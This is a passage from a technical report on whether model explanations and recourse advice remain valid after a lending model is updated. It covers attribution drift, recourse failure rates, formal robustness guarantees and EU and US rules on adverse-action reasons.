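The theorems describe the worst case, and a trained model may be less extreme than versions B and C, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. They proved that, for a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well attributions predict whether raising a feature increases the output on average, and whether changing it affects the output more than changing most other features would. To find the true answers, they varied each feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets. On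 the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing, perhaps partly because the features were single pixels.

The theorems also concern an attribution at a single input. In the table, versions A and B have the same SHAP value at x = 1, but at x = 0.8 the values are 0.8 and 1.2. A lender that compares explanations for many similar applicants could therefore detect the change. But with one feature, each SHAP value is the score minus a constant, so the lender would learn as much by comparing the scores.

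The theorems also do not cover every model or question. For a linear model, the attributions identify the behaviour exactly. The gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature, while complete and linear methods still may not.

Caraker and colleagues later proved a theorem that isn't limited to additive methods. When features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features (Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" differently). With the two income columns, a faithful ranking puts annual income first for the old version and monthly income first for the new one, so it isn't stable. A ranking that ties them can be stable but doesn't order every pair. Caraker and colleagues describe the two results as complementary, since theirs depends on correlated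 features and the earlier one on linearity.

### Measuring the change directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit change in a feature. The lender wants to know whether it ever changes by ε or more while the feature moves by up to δ. With n random trials, Bilodeau and colleagues' test detects such a change with a probability of at least

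1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ,

and never raises a false alarm when the output does not respond to the feature. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a probability of 92%. The cost rises steeply when features have to vary together. For ten features at once, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 trials for a probability above 90%.

A lender that still has the old version can apply the same idea to an update. Running both versions on the same applicants gives D directly, including any constant shift, and shows whose decisions change. Running both on altered copies of the applicants' data shows whether the two versions respond differently to a higher income or a better credit score. The delta attributions can suggest which features to alter first, though a feature with a delta attribution of zero may still be worth testing a few times.

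## Does an explanation of one version still describe the next?

After a lender updates its model, it still has the explanations it computed for the old version. Recomputing them all takes time, and some applicants may already be acting on theirs. If the old explanations describe the new version well enough, the lender can keep most of them.

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested this directly by applying a fraud detector's old explanations to its updated versions.

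### Testing old explanations on a new model

The data are card transactions with 376 features, in chronological order. Ozechi trained an anomaly detector called an Isolation Forest on the earliest 60%, about 354,000 transactions, and divided the rest into four windows of 59,054. An Isolation Forest splits the data at random until it has separated each transaction from the others. Unusual transactions tend to need fewer splits, so they get higher anomaly scores.

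At each split, the explainer, ExIFFI, divides the number of training transactions before the split by the number that remain with the transaction afterwards. It gives the result as a score to the feature used for the split. If a split on the amount puts a transaction in a group of 10 out of 1,000, the amount gets a score of 100. ExIFFI adds up each feature's scores over all the trees.

To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced the five features with the highest attributions by their medians in the training data and computed

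|score after replacement − original score| / original score.

For example, if the score falls from 0.600 to 0.579, the fidelity is 0.035. For each window, Ozechi ran this test on a detector updated with data up to that window, using three sets of five features. One set came from the updated detector's explanation, one came from the original detector's explanation, and one was random.

| Window | Fresh explanation | Old explanation | Random features | Old ÷ fresh |
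|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.0019 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.0019 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.0019 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.0021 | 0.72 |

The top features from the old explanations still affected the updated detector's score, changing it about 14 to 16 times as much as random features did. But they had only 72 to 77% of the effect of the top features from fresh explanations, and this gap did not widen over the four windows.

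Random features are an easy comparison, however, because many of a transaction's values are probably close to typical, and replacing those with medians would barely change any detector's output. An old explanation might do well just by picking out the transaction's unusual values. A harder comparison would replace the five values furthest from their medians, without using an explainer.

The test also doesn't measure the direction of a feature's effect. If a feature that used to raise the score now lowered it by the same amount, an old explanation would still pass. This matters for a lender that uses explanations to tell applicants which features counted against them.

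### Where the gap comes from

The gap stayed about the same from the first window to the fourth, even though the average distance Ozechi measured between the old and new feature distributions rose by about 30%. If drift caused the gap, the gap would probably have grown too.

Retraining noise alone could produce a gap like this, because each forest's own top five features will usually suit it best. Ozechi did not retrain the detector on the original data with a new seed, so the study cannot separate this effect from drift.

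The preprint also describes the retrained detectors in two ways. In the methods section, each was trained on a single window, but in the results section, the detectors in this comparison were trained on all data up to their window. These may be two separate sets of detectors, because the one trained on the fourth window alone had a fidelity of 0.029 on its own explanations, compared with 0.041 for that window in the table. If the detectors in this comparison were trained on single windows, the change in sample size could itself have changed the explanations, because a single window has only a sixth as many transactions as the original training set.

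### Whether fidelity falls over time

Ozechi also tested the original detector's explanations on its own scores, without any update. Their fidelity fell by 9.1%, from 0.0349 in the first window to 0.0317 in the fourth, which Ozechi interprets as a loss of fidelity under drift.

But the detector trained only on the fourth window also had lower fidelity on that window (0.0289) than on the first (0.0306), and distance from the training data cannot explain that difference. The later transactions may have been less unusual, or more features may have contributed to their scores. In the original detector, the top five features' share of total attribution fell from 18% to 17%. When more features contribute to a score, replacing five of them changes it less, even if the explanation ranks every feature correctly.

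Ozechi describes the data as showing covariate shift without concept drift. More than half of the features had shifted significantly in every window, and two tests found no significant concept drift. One checked whether a fraud classifier trained on the early data became less accurate, and the other whether adding the fraud label helped a classifier tell old transactions from new ones. About 96% of transactions are labelled "not fraud", so the label could add little to accuracy even if the patterns of fraud had changed. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that there was no concept drift.

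The question makes little difference for this detector, because an Isolation Forest never uses the fraud labels, but it does limit what a lender can infer from the study. A model trained on repayment records would learn from concept drift, so its old explanations might fit the updated model much less well. The study supports recomputing explanations after an update, but it covers only one dataset, one type of detector and one explainer, so it gives no general estimate of how much fidelity old explanations lose.

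### Recomputing only where something changed

Some models update continuously as new records arrive, which makes it impractical to recompute every explanation after each update. Haug and colleagues developed CDLEEDS, a method that finds the parts of the input space where attributions have probably changed, so that an operator can recompute only the attributions there.

Because of additivity, a change in the output minus the baseline output shows that at least one attribution has changed, so an operator can detect it without computing any attributions. Running the new model on every past applicant would still be slow, so CDLEEDS groups similar records and uses new arrivals to monitor each group:

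1. Compute the model's output for the new record and subtract its output for a running average of past records.
2. Pass the record down a tree of groups to the one whose centre it most resembles, and store the difference there. Each group keeps up to 200 recent records.
3. If the group now contains a record too unlike its centre, split the group, using the two most dissimilar records as the new centres.
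4. Otherwise, compare the average difference in the older half of the group's records with the average in the newer half. Raise an alert if a t-test finds a significant change.
5. Remove groups that have stopped receiving records.

The operator recomputes a past applicant's attributions only if there is an alert for the applicant's group or the applicant moves to a different group. Haug and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on four data streams, following 100 records in each.

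| Stream | Recalculations avoided | Average deviation from current SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80% | 0.10 |
| Bank marketing | 96% | 0.16 |
| TüEyeQ (IQ test answers) | 96% | 0.45 |
| Electricity | 56% | 0.11 |

Haug and colleagues call these deviations negligible because attributions reached 17.5 on Adult and −24 on Electricity. But those are extreme values, and a deviation of 0.1 could still reorder features with small scores. Top-k overlap would measure more directly whether people would have received the right reasons. The largest deviation was on TüEyeQ, the only one of the four streams with natural drift. The researchers created drift in the others by shuffling the values of important features.

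Logistic regression is also a poor test of whether the method can find local changes, because a change to one weight changes the attributions for almost everyone. Much of the saving probably came from skipping periods when the model barely changed, rather than from identifying the affected groups.

CDLEEDS can miss a change because it monitors only the sum of the attributions. For example, the earlier update to weights of (3, ⅔) changed an applicant's attributions but not the score. For a group of similar applicants centred on this one, the average difference would stay almost the same, so CDLEEDS would not raise an alert. A missed change is worse than a false alarm because it leaves a wrong explanation in place, while a false alarm only causes an unnecessary recalculation. An operator could reduce the risk of missed changes by also recomputing a small random sample of explanations at regular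 intervals.

### How often old advice fails

Recomputing an explanation comes too late for someone who has already acted on the old one. The problem is clearest when a lender tells applicants exactly what to change to get approved, which researchers call algorithmic recourse. A common method searches for a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the applicant's data that would reverse the decision.

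A change just large enough to get an applicant approved leaves little margin for a model update. Suppose the lender rejects applicants whose risk score 2x₁ + x₂ exceeds 4, where x₁ is the credit shortfall. An applicant at (1, 3) scores 5 and could get approved by cutting the shortfall from 1 to 0.5, which lowers the score to exactly 4. If the lender meanwhile fine-tunes the model and the score becomes 3x₁ + x₂, an applicant who followed this advice scores 4.5 and is rejected again. Cutting the shortfall to 0.3 would have been enough under both versions, but it takes more effort.

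Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, proved a general form of this trade-off. If updates move the decision boundary at random, with no tendency in either direction, cheaper advice is on average at least as likely to fail as more expensive advice. They also estimated the failure rate for a linear model whose boundary moves a distance δ against applicants without changing direction:

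failure rate = 1 − e^(−ρδ).

1/ρ is how far past the old boundary applicants who follow the advice end up, on average. The formula assumes these distances follow an exponential distribution. If the average is 0.5 and the boundary moves by 0.2, 33% of the advice fails.

To measure failure rates on real data, Rawal and colleagues trained a model on one dataset and generated advice for everyone it rejected. They then trained a second model with the same settings on a shifted dataset and counted how often it would still reject people who had followed the advice. The table gives the failure rates for counterfactual explanations.

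| Model | Bail decisions, 1978 to 1980 | School grades, Jordan to Kuwait | German Credit, original to corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76% | 37% |
| XGBoost | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Smaller neural network | 91% | 50% | No advice found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

Failure rates ranged from 0 to 100%, and model accuracy did not predict them. On the bail data, logistic regression was 94% accurate before the update and 95% after it, yet almost all its advice failed. Switching to a second method of generating advice, which recommends only feature values already present in the data, cut the support vector machine's failure rate from 100% to 3% on the bail data but raised it from 0% to 100% on German Credit. The school comparison is the least like a normal update, because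 it moves a model between countries and has fewer than 130 students in each.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju ran similar tests in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). They compared counterfactual explanations with ROAR, their method for finding advice that works across a range of nearby models. The cost in the table is the total size of the recommended changes.

| Change in the data | Model | Counterfactual: failed | ROAR: failed | Counterfactual: cost | ROAR: cost |
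|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, corrected | Logistic regression | 46% | 6% | 1.02 | 3.13 |
| German Credit, corrected | Neural network | 53% | 28% | 0.55 | 1.83 |
| Small-business loans, different period | Logistic regression | 69% | 2% | 3.57 | 3.14 |
| Small-business loans, different period | Neural network | 48% | 3% | 3.78 | 4.90 |
| Student grades, different school | Logistic regression | 71% | 33% | 8.37 | 10.88 |
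| Student grades, different school | Neural network | 52% | 3% | 10.09 | 21.05 |

About half or more of the counterfactual advice failed in every row. ROAR's advice failed less often but usually required larger changes from applicants, about three times as large on German Credit. Some of ROAR's advice failed on the original model, before any update, including 22% of its advice for the neural network on German Credit.

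The two studies found very different failure rates in one comparison, so a lender cannot estimate its own rate from either. For logistic regression on the corrected German Credit data, Rawal and colleagues found that 4% of counterfactual advice failed, while Upadhyay and colleagues found 46%, with large variation between runs. Both used the same data correction and general method, so details such as how far past the decision boundary the search went may account for much of the difference.

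These rates also don't isolate the effect of data shifts. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which retraining on the same data was enough to invalidate advice.

### When the advice changes the data

König and colleagues studied another cause of failure, when many people follow the same advice. In their example, a company screens job applicants for programming skill with a model that favours people with a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. If the company advises rejected applicants to increase their activity, some will use tools that generate it automatically. Activity then stops indicating skill, and the next version of the model may ignore it. A degree is more likely to keep its value because studying for it improves the applicant's skill.

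In a simulation based on college admissions data, König and colleagues updated the model on data, a third of which came from people who had followed the advice. These people's acceptance rate dropped by nearly 80% with both counterfactual explanations and a standard method that accounts for cause and effect. It did not change with a third method, which recommends only changes that make applicants better qualified.

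The simulation shows how badly advice can fail, but 80% is not a typical rate, because König and colleagues deliberately made it easier to change an indicator of ability than to improve the ability itself. They also assumed that all rejected applicants followed the advice. In another case they constructed, even genuine improvement is not enough. People who earn a degree after a rejection are less able than those who already had one, in a way the model cannot observe, so the updated model gives the degree less weight and rejects them again.

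### Choosing an update that honours old advice

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi argue in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) that lenders should share the work of keeping advice valid. They ran 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets with three methods, including ROAR, that aim to produce durable advice. They trained the first model on one half of each dataset and its possible replacements on the other half, so most cases where the advice failed should reflect ordinary variation in samples and training rather than a change in the population.

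Advice that survived more updates tended to burden demographic groups more unequally, measured by how much people must change to follow it and how often each group needs it. Durable advice steers people towards regions of the data where approvals are common, and these mostly reflect the majority's circumstances. Requiring more durability sometimes widened the inequality further even when nearly all the advice already survived.

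Ganesh and colleagues propose that the lender train several equally good models and deploy the one that honours the most old advice. If a piece of advice works under a randomly chosen model with probability p, the probability that it works under at least one of k independently chosen models is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.5 and ten models, the formula gives 99.9%. But it covers one applicant at a time, and the lender can deploy only one model for everyone. If the advice still works for half the applicants under one candidate model and for the other half under another, deploying either model leaves half of them with advice that no longer works.

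In the experiments, choosing the best of ten models increased the share of advice that remained valid, and choosing from 100 increased it further. The gains were largest when about half the advice would have remained valid anyway, and small when almost all or almost none would have. The approach requires the lender to keep a record of its advice, and it does not help applicants who take that advice to another lender.

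## Can a guarantee about an explanation survive a model update?

Past updates show how often explanations have changed, but a lender may want to know whether the next update can change them. A guarantee is a proof that an explanation will stay within stated limits under every change of a stated kind and size.

A guarantee about an explanation can survive a model update only if it covers changes to the model. Many guarantees instead cover changes to the input. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for instance, certifies pixels of an image classifier's heat map against input noise up to a chosen size. Such a certificate applies to one fixed model. A linear model with weights (2, 1) has the same gradient for every input, so no change to the input can alter a gradient explanation. The same is true of a model with weights (1, 2), yet an update from the first model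 to the second reverses the ranking of the features.

### A bound for SHAP values

Suppose the old and new versions' outputs differ by at most ε on every input the explainer queries, and both explanations use the same reference data. The delta attribution is the SHAP value of the difference D, which lies between −ε and ε. Since v_D(S) is an average of such differences, it lies in the same range, and it can change by at most 2ε when a feature joins the set. A SHAP value is a weighted average of these changes, so

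|φᵢ(B) − φᵢ(A)| ≤ 2ε.

Suppose an applicant's SHAP values are 0.30 for credit and 0.20 for income. If ε is 0.02, each value can move by at most 2ε, or 0.04, so credit stays at or above 0.26 and income at or below 0.24. In general, two features keep their order if the gap between their values exceeds 4ε. If ε is 0.03, the bound would allow credit to fall to 0.24 and income to rise to 0.26, so it no longer guarantees the order.

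A closer look at the Shapley formula gives a better result. Subtracting one feature's value from another's leaves

φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ],

where the sum runs over the sets that contain neither feature and the weights add up to 1. An update can therefore change the gap by at most 2ε, because the two values cannot both move by 2ε in opposite directions. The order of 0.30 and 0.20 is safe at 0.03 after all, and at any ε below 0.05.

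The bound is looser than necessary when an update adds 0.3 to every score, because ε is 0.3 but no SHAP value changes. Replacing 2ε with the largest value of D minus the smallest, which is zero here, fixes this.

Finding ε is harder. With 10 features and 100 reference applicants, an exact explanation of one applicant takes about 100,000 queries. A lender that ran all of these queries on the new version to measure ε could use the results to compute the new SHAP values. The bound saves work only if the lender can find an upper limit on ε without running those queries. In a linear model whose weights each change by at most δ, for example, an applicant's score changes by at most δ times the sum of the applicant's absolute feature values.

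### Agreement on real applicants is not enough

Comparing the two versions only on past applicants can miss changes that affect interventional SHAP, which also evaluates the model on mixtures of different people's records. In the earlier example of the two income columns, no real applicant's score changed, but the score of a mixture with an annual figure of 1 and a monthly figure of −1 would go from 2 to −2.

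Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, worked out which inputs the two versions must agree on. Their results cover explainers that remove features and record how the output changes, including SHAP and LIME. For SHAP, they prove that the Euclidean distance between the old and new attributions is at most

2√d × ε,

where d is the number of features. This also follows from the limit of 2ε per feature. With 23 features and an ε of 0.02, the distance is at most 0.19. The same bound holds for an explainer that removes one feature at a time, while LIME's depends on its settings.

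If the explainer fills in removed features from a fixed baseline or from the reference data at large, the theorem takes ε as the largest gap over all possible inputs. If it fills them in consistently with the known features, ε is the largest gap over realistic inputs only. Lin and colleagues also cover the case in between. Suppose a share q of the queries for a feature set are realistic, the versions differ by at most ε on those, and no output exceeds B in absolute value. Then the versions' values of v(S) differ by at most

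εq + 2B(1 − q).

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so 1 can replace 2B when the model outputs probabilities. If the versions agree to within 0.01 on realistic inputs and 90% of the queries for every feature set are realistic, v(S) can change by at most 0.109. Each SHAP value could then change by almost 0.22, so a small share of unrealistic queries can greatly weaken the guarantee.

Conditional SHAP values avoid this problem in theory, but the theorem applies only if the explainer computes them exactly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that estimating them is complex and prone to error. The theorem also uses the largest gap, which may not appear in a test sample.

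Conditional values also have weaker guarantees when the input changes. If features are strongly correlated, a small change in one can sharply alter the values the explainer fills in for another. A lender may therefore have to choose between protection against model updates and protection against small errors in an applicant's data.

To test the result for model changes, Lin and colleagues built two logistic regressions with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1). When the first two features were identical, the models agreed on all realistic inputs. Conditional SHAP values barely differed between the models, while the other two kinds could differ greatly. The advantage of conditional values shrank as the researchers made the two features less correlated.

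Lin and colleagues also ran the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. On a wine-quality dataset with 11 features, the correlation between old and new attributions fell to nearly zero for SHAP but stayed around 0.5 for Integrated Gradients. Lin and colleagues say their theorem suggests this result, but an upper limit on how much attributions can change does not imply that they will change. Neither experiment used a model updated on new data, so they do not show how close ordinary updates come to the limit. Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative.

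They also infer that attributions should stay similar after accurate distillation or quantisation. For interventional SHAP, this requires the compressed model to match the original on inputs that combine feature values from different records, which an accuracy test does not check. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) raises the related problem that quantisation can change the advice given to applicants even when accuracy stays the same.

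### Why gradients have no such bound

Suppose a model's output is x and an update adds 0.01 × sin(1000x). The output changes by at most 0.01, so a SHAP value can change by at most 0.02. But the update adds 10 × cos(1000x) to the gradient, which was 1 everywhere and now ranges from −9 to 11. A sine wave with the same amplitude but a higher frequency would change the gradient even more, so a limit on the change in outputs does not by itself limit the change in gradients.

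Ordinary training is unlikely to add such a fast ripple, but a guarantee must rule it out, and limiting the curvature does so. If D stays within ε of zero everywhere and its second derivative never exceeds K in size, a standard result in calculus limits the change in the gradient to √(2Kε). With ε = 0.01 and K = 2, the limit is 0.2. For the ripple, K is 10,000 and the limit is about 14. The theory of Meyer and colleagues also depends on curvature, but it starts from the change in the weights instead of the output.

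### Certificates for small weight changes

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, developed a certificate for gradients that covers every update that changes each weight by no more than a fixed percentage. They replace each weight with a range and carry the ranges through the network's calculations, forward to the output and then back to the inputs. This gives a range for each gradient that is certain to contain its value after any such update.

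If a linear model has weights of 2 for credit and 1 for income, and each can change by up to 2.5%, the gradient for credit stays between 1.95 and 2.05 and the gradient for income between 0.975 and 1.025, so their order cannot change. In a deep network, the ranges can become too wide to be useful, because the calculation combines worst cases that may never occur together. Wicker and colleagues therefore add the total width of the gradient ranges to the training loss, which penalises wide ranges.

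They tested the certificates with weight changes of up to 2.5% on small images of skin conditions and chest X-rays. The certificates were useful only for networks trained in this way. This training lowered accuracy by 5% on the skin images and 3% on the X-rays.

The certificates also ruled out only updates that would make the gradients resemble any of 20 patterns, each a small square near a corner of the image. This helps against someone trying to plant a misleading heat map, but it does not guarantee that the most important features stay the same, as a lender would want.

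A range of 2.5% is also narrow. The earlier fine-tuning from (2, 1) to (3, 1) changed one weight by 50%, and retraining a network from a new seed usually gives it completely different weights. Because the range is a percentage, a weight of zero must stay at zero, so the certificate cannot cover an update that makes a linear model start using a feature it previously ignored. After an update, a developer can easily check whether every weight has stayed within its range.

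### Advice that works after every permitted update

For counterfactual explanations, the guarantee is that an applicant who follows the advice will still get approved after the update. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2023), in *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, define the permitted updates as those that move each weight and bias by at most δ. They calculate whether any model updated this way would reject the applicant. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) illustrates the calculation with a model whose two weights can each move by up to 0.1, so that every input has a range of possible outputs.

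The earlier lending example shows the burden this places on the applicant. The lender rejects anyone whose risk score 2x₁ + x₂ exceeds 4, and the applicant has a credit shortfall of 1 and an income shortfall of 3. We assume that the threshold stays fixed and the applicant can change only the credit shortfall.

| Largest change in each weight | Credit shortfall needed | Size of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
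| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | −2.00 | 3.00 |

To guarantee approval after changes of up to 1 in each weight, the applicant must raise their credit score to 2 units above the benchmark, an improvement six times as large as the original one. Much of this increase may be unnecessary. The earlier fine-tuning changed the credit weight by 1 but left the income weight alone, and a credit score 0.33 units above the benchmark was enough for approval. The guarantee requires a higher score because it must also cover updates that double the weight on the applicant's low income.

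Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*, find such advice for neural networks by alternating between two searches. The first looks for the smallest change that works for every model on a list, which initially contains only the original model. The second looks for the permitted update under which that advice does worst, and adds it to the list. The process stops when even the worst update would approve an applicant who followed the advice. To keep the advice realistic, the method considers only combinations of the applicant's data and nearby training records that every permitted update would approve. If no such records exist, the method cannot guarantee any advice.

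The researchers generated advice for 50 people in each of four datasets and tested it on 20 retrained networks. The table compares their method with ordinary counterfactual explanations and with Robust Bayesian Recourse, which is designed to produce durable advice but has no worst-case guarantee. Each cell gives the share of advice that still worked and the average size of the recommended change.

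| Dataset | Ordinary advice | Robust Bayesian Recourse | Guaranteed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 89%, 0.175 | 100%, 0.031 | 100%, 0.046 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 57%, 0.170 | 100%, 0.043 | 100%, 0.039 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 84%, 0.148 | 90%, 0.050 | 100%, 0.058 |
| HELOC | 49%, 0.045 | 80%, 0.038 | 100%, 0.057 |

On three datasets, guaranteed advice required less change than ordinary advice, evidently because the search for ordinary advice missed better solutions. Ordinary advice has to satisfy only the original model, so with a perfect search it would never require more change than guaranteed advice. Compared with Robust Bayesian Recourse, guaranteed advice required about 50% more change on Adult and HELOC, 16% more on Give Me Some Credit and slightly less on COMPAS.

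The 100% success rate is an experimental result that the proof doesn't guarantee. The retrained networks started from new seeds, and half of them were also trained on twice as much data, so nothing kept their weights within δ of the old ones. Jiang and colleagues also tuned every method to maximise the share of advice that survived retraining. With only 50 people per dataset, there is an 8% chance of missing a problem that affects one person in 20.

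### Probabilistic guarantees

Because very different weights can give similar predictions, a limit on weight changes excludes many harmless updates. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, allow the weights to change by any amount. They limit the outputs instead, in three ways:

- At every input, the new model's approval probability equals the old model's on average over the possible updates.
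- This probability varies little between updates for realistic inputs.
- No version's output changes by more than γ per unit change in the input.

Let m be the old model, M the new one and x the applicant's data after following the advice. Hamman and colleagues draw k random points xᵢ around x, with standard deviation σ in each feature, and compute a stability score:

R = average of [ m(xᵢ) − γ‖x − xᵢ‖ ].

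The score is high if the old model confidently approves people throughout the neighbourhood. The theorem states that the new model's approval probability M(x) is at least R − ε with a probability of at least

1 − exp( −kε² / [8(γₘ + γ)²σ²] ),

where γₘ is the old model's own limit on sensitivity. With k = 1,000, σ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and both limits equal to 1, the chance of failure is at most 0.04%. If R is at least 0.55, the applicant will almost certainly still get approved.

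However, the theorem also requires each possible new model's average output around x to be within ε′ of the old model's, where ε′ is less than half of ε. In this example, the average approval probability near the advice may change by no more than 0.025. Drawing more points reduces the sampling error but does not relax this condition. If the neighbourhood shrinks to the single point x, the condition directly limits the change in approval probability at x to ε′, so the conclusion follows immediately. The theorem therefore helps a lender only if the lender has another reason to expect little change near the advice.

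Updates on new data can also violate the first of the three conditions. If a recession makes the lender stricter with everyone, the new approval probabilities are lower on average, and the guarantee does not apply. *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) offers a similar guarantee for a broader class of updates.

The score can also be too strict to use. The version of HELOC that Hamman and colleagues used has 40 features. At their setting of σ = 0.1, the random points lie about 0.63 from x on average. If γ is 1, R cannot exceed 0.37 even where the old model gives approval a probability of 1, so no advice could qualify. A smaller σ would lower this penalty, but γ would usually still be unknown. In their experiments, Hamman and colleagues replaced the penalty with the difference between m(x) and m(xᵢ), and they acknowledge that this version lacks the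 theoretical guarantee.

The relaxed score still led to much more durable advice. Hamman and colleagues started with the advice that required the smallest total change to the features, measured as the sum of absolute changes with each feature scaled from 0 to 1. They adjusted this advice until its score was high enough, then tested it on 50 networks retrained with different seeds.

| Dataset | Cheapest advice: still worked | Adjusted advice: still worked | Cheapest: cost | Adjusted: cost |
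|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 38.8% | 98.2% | 0.40 | 1.02 |
| German Credit | 58.8% | 98.0% | 1.42 | 4.81 |
| Fetal heart recordings | 74.6% | 100% | 0.21 | 1.11 |

The adjusted advice required changes 2.6 to 5.3 times as large as the unadjusted advice did. ROAR, the method of Upadhyay and colleagues, required even larger changes on all three datasets, and its advice remained valid after the model update slightly less often.

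No score of this kind can guarantee that advice will stay valid if someone sets out to invalidate it. Hamman and colleagues prove that for any piece of advice, one can build a model almost identical to the old one that rejects anyone who follows that advice.

### Guarantees for all nearly optimal models

The guarantee in *ElliCE* (2026) covers updated models that fit the data almost as well as the best model. A formula gives the worst prediction among them, so the method does not have to search for the worst update.

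A linear model shows how such a formula can work. Suppose the permitted models are those whose mean squared error exceeds the minimum by at most ε. If the features are standardised and Σ is their correlation matrix, the score of an applicant x can differ from the best model's by at most

√(ε xᵀΣ⁻¹x).

If two features have a correlation of 0.95 and ε is 0.01, the score can change by about 0.10 for an applicant at (1, 1), a common combination, and by 0.63 for one at (1, −1), an unusual combination. Advice that leads to an unusual combination therefore needs a much larger margin, even if it asks for a smaller change.

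This approach suits retraining noise, since a new seed usually gives a model that fits the old data about as well. It is less suited to concept drift, because a model that fits new borrowers well may fit the old data badly and so fall outside the guarantee. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) instead guarantees advice for a model change of a given size, and illustrates this with a model first trained on 70% of the available data. To use this guarantee, a lender must estimate the size of its next update before it gives the advice. It could base the estimate on past updates, but a sudden change in the economy could produce a larger update.

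## Does the law require explanations to be redone when a model changes?

The law generally does not require explanations to be redone when a model changes. EU and US rules on explaining refusals concern a decision that a lender has already made, so the explanation must describe the version of the model that made it. Under other rules, whether a changed system needs a new assessment depends on safety, performance or legal compliance. A change in the attributions, however large, is neither necessary nor sufficient to require one.

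### Which version an explanation must describe

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of "the decision taken".

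Article 86 has no rule about model versions or updates, but an explanation of a newer version would not describe the decision taken. The article also sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, so a request could arrive after the lender has retired the version that made the decision.

The right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, also covers automated decisions, and *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* analyses how the two provisions interact.

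In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, including the principal ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, states in its official commentary (*Comment for 1002.9*) that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The reasons must therefore reflect the version of the model that scored the application.

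The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against them. For example, a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. If an update reversed a feature's effect, the notices for the old and new versions could be worded identically. But the lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

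On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew its two circulars on applying these rules to complex models, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In the first, issued in 2022, it told lenders not to use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). In the second, it warned that the checklist in the regulation's sample forms was often not enough (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023).

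The duty comes from the regulation, so it still applies. The withdrawal notice covered 67 documents and did not question the content of any of them, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*. Amendments to Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026, but the main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. Two days later, the CFPB revised its procedures for examining lenders but kept a module on models, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures*.

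The CFPB may also have issued newer guidance. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a Circular 2026-03, dated May 5, 2026, on giving reasons when a lender uses machine learning. Liput's summary closely resembles the withdrawn 2022 circular, so a lender should confirm with the CFPB that the new one exists before relying on it.

### Which updates need a new assessment

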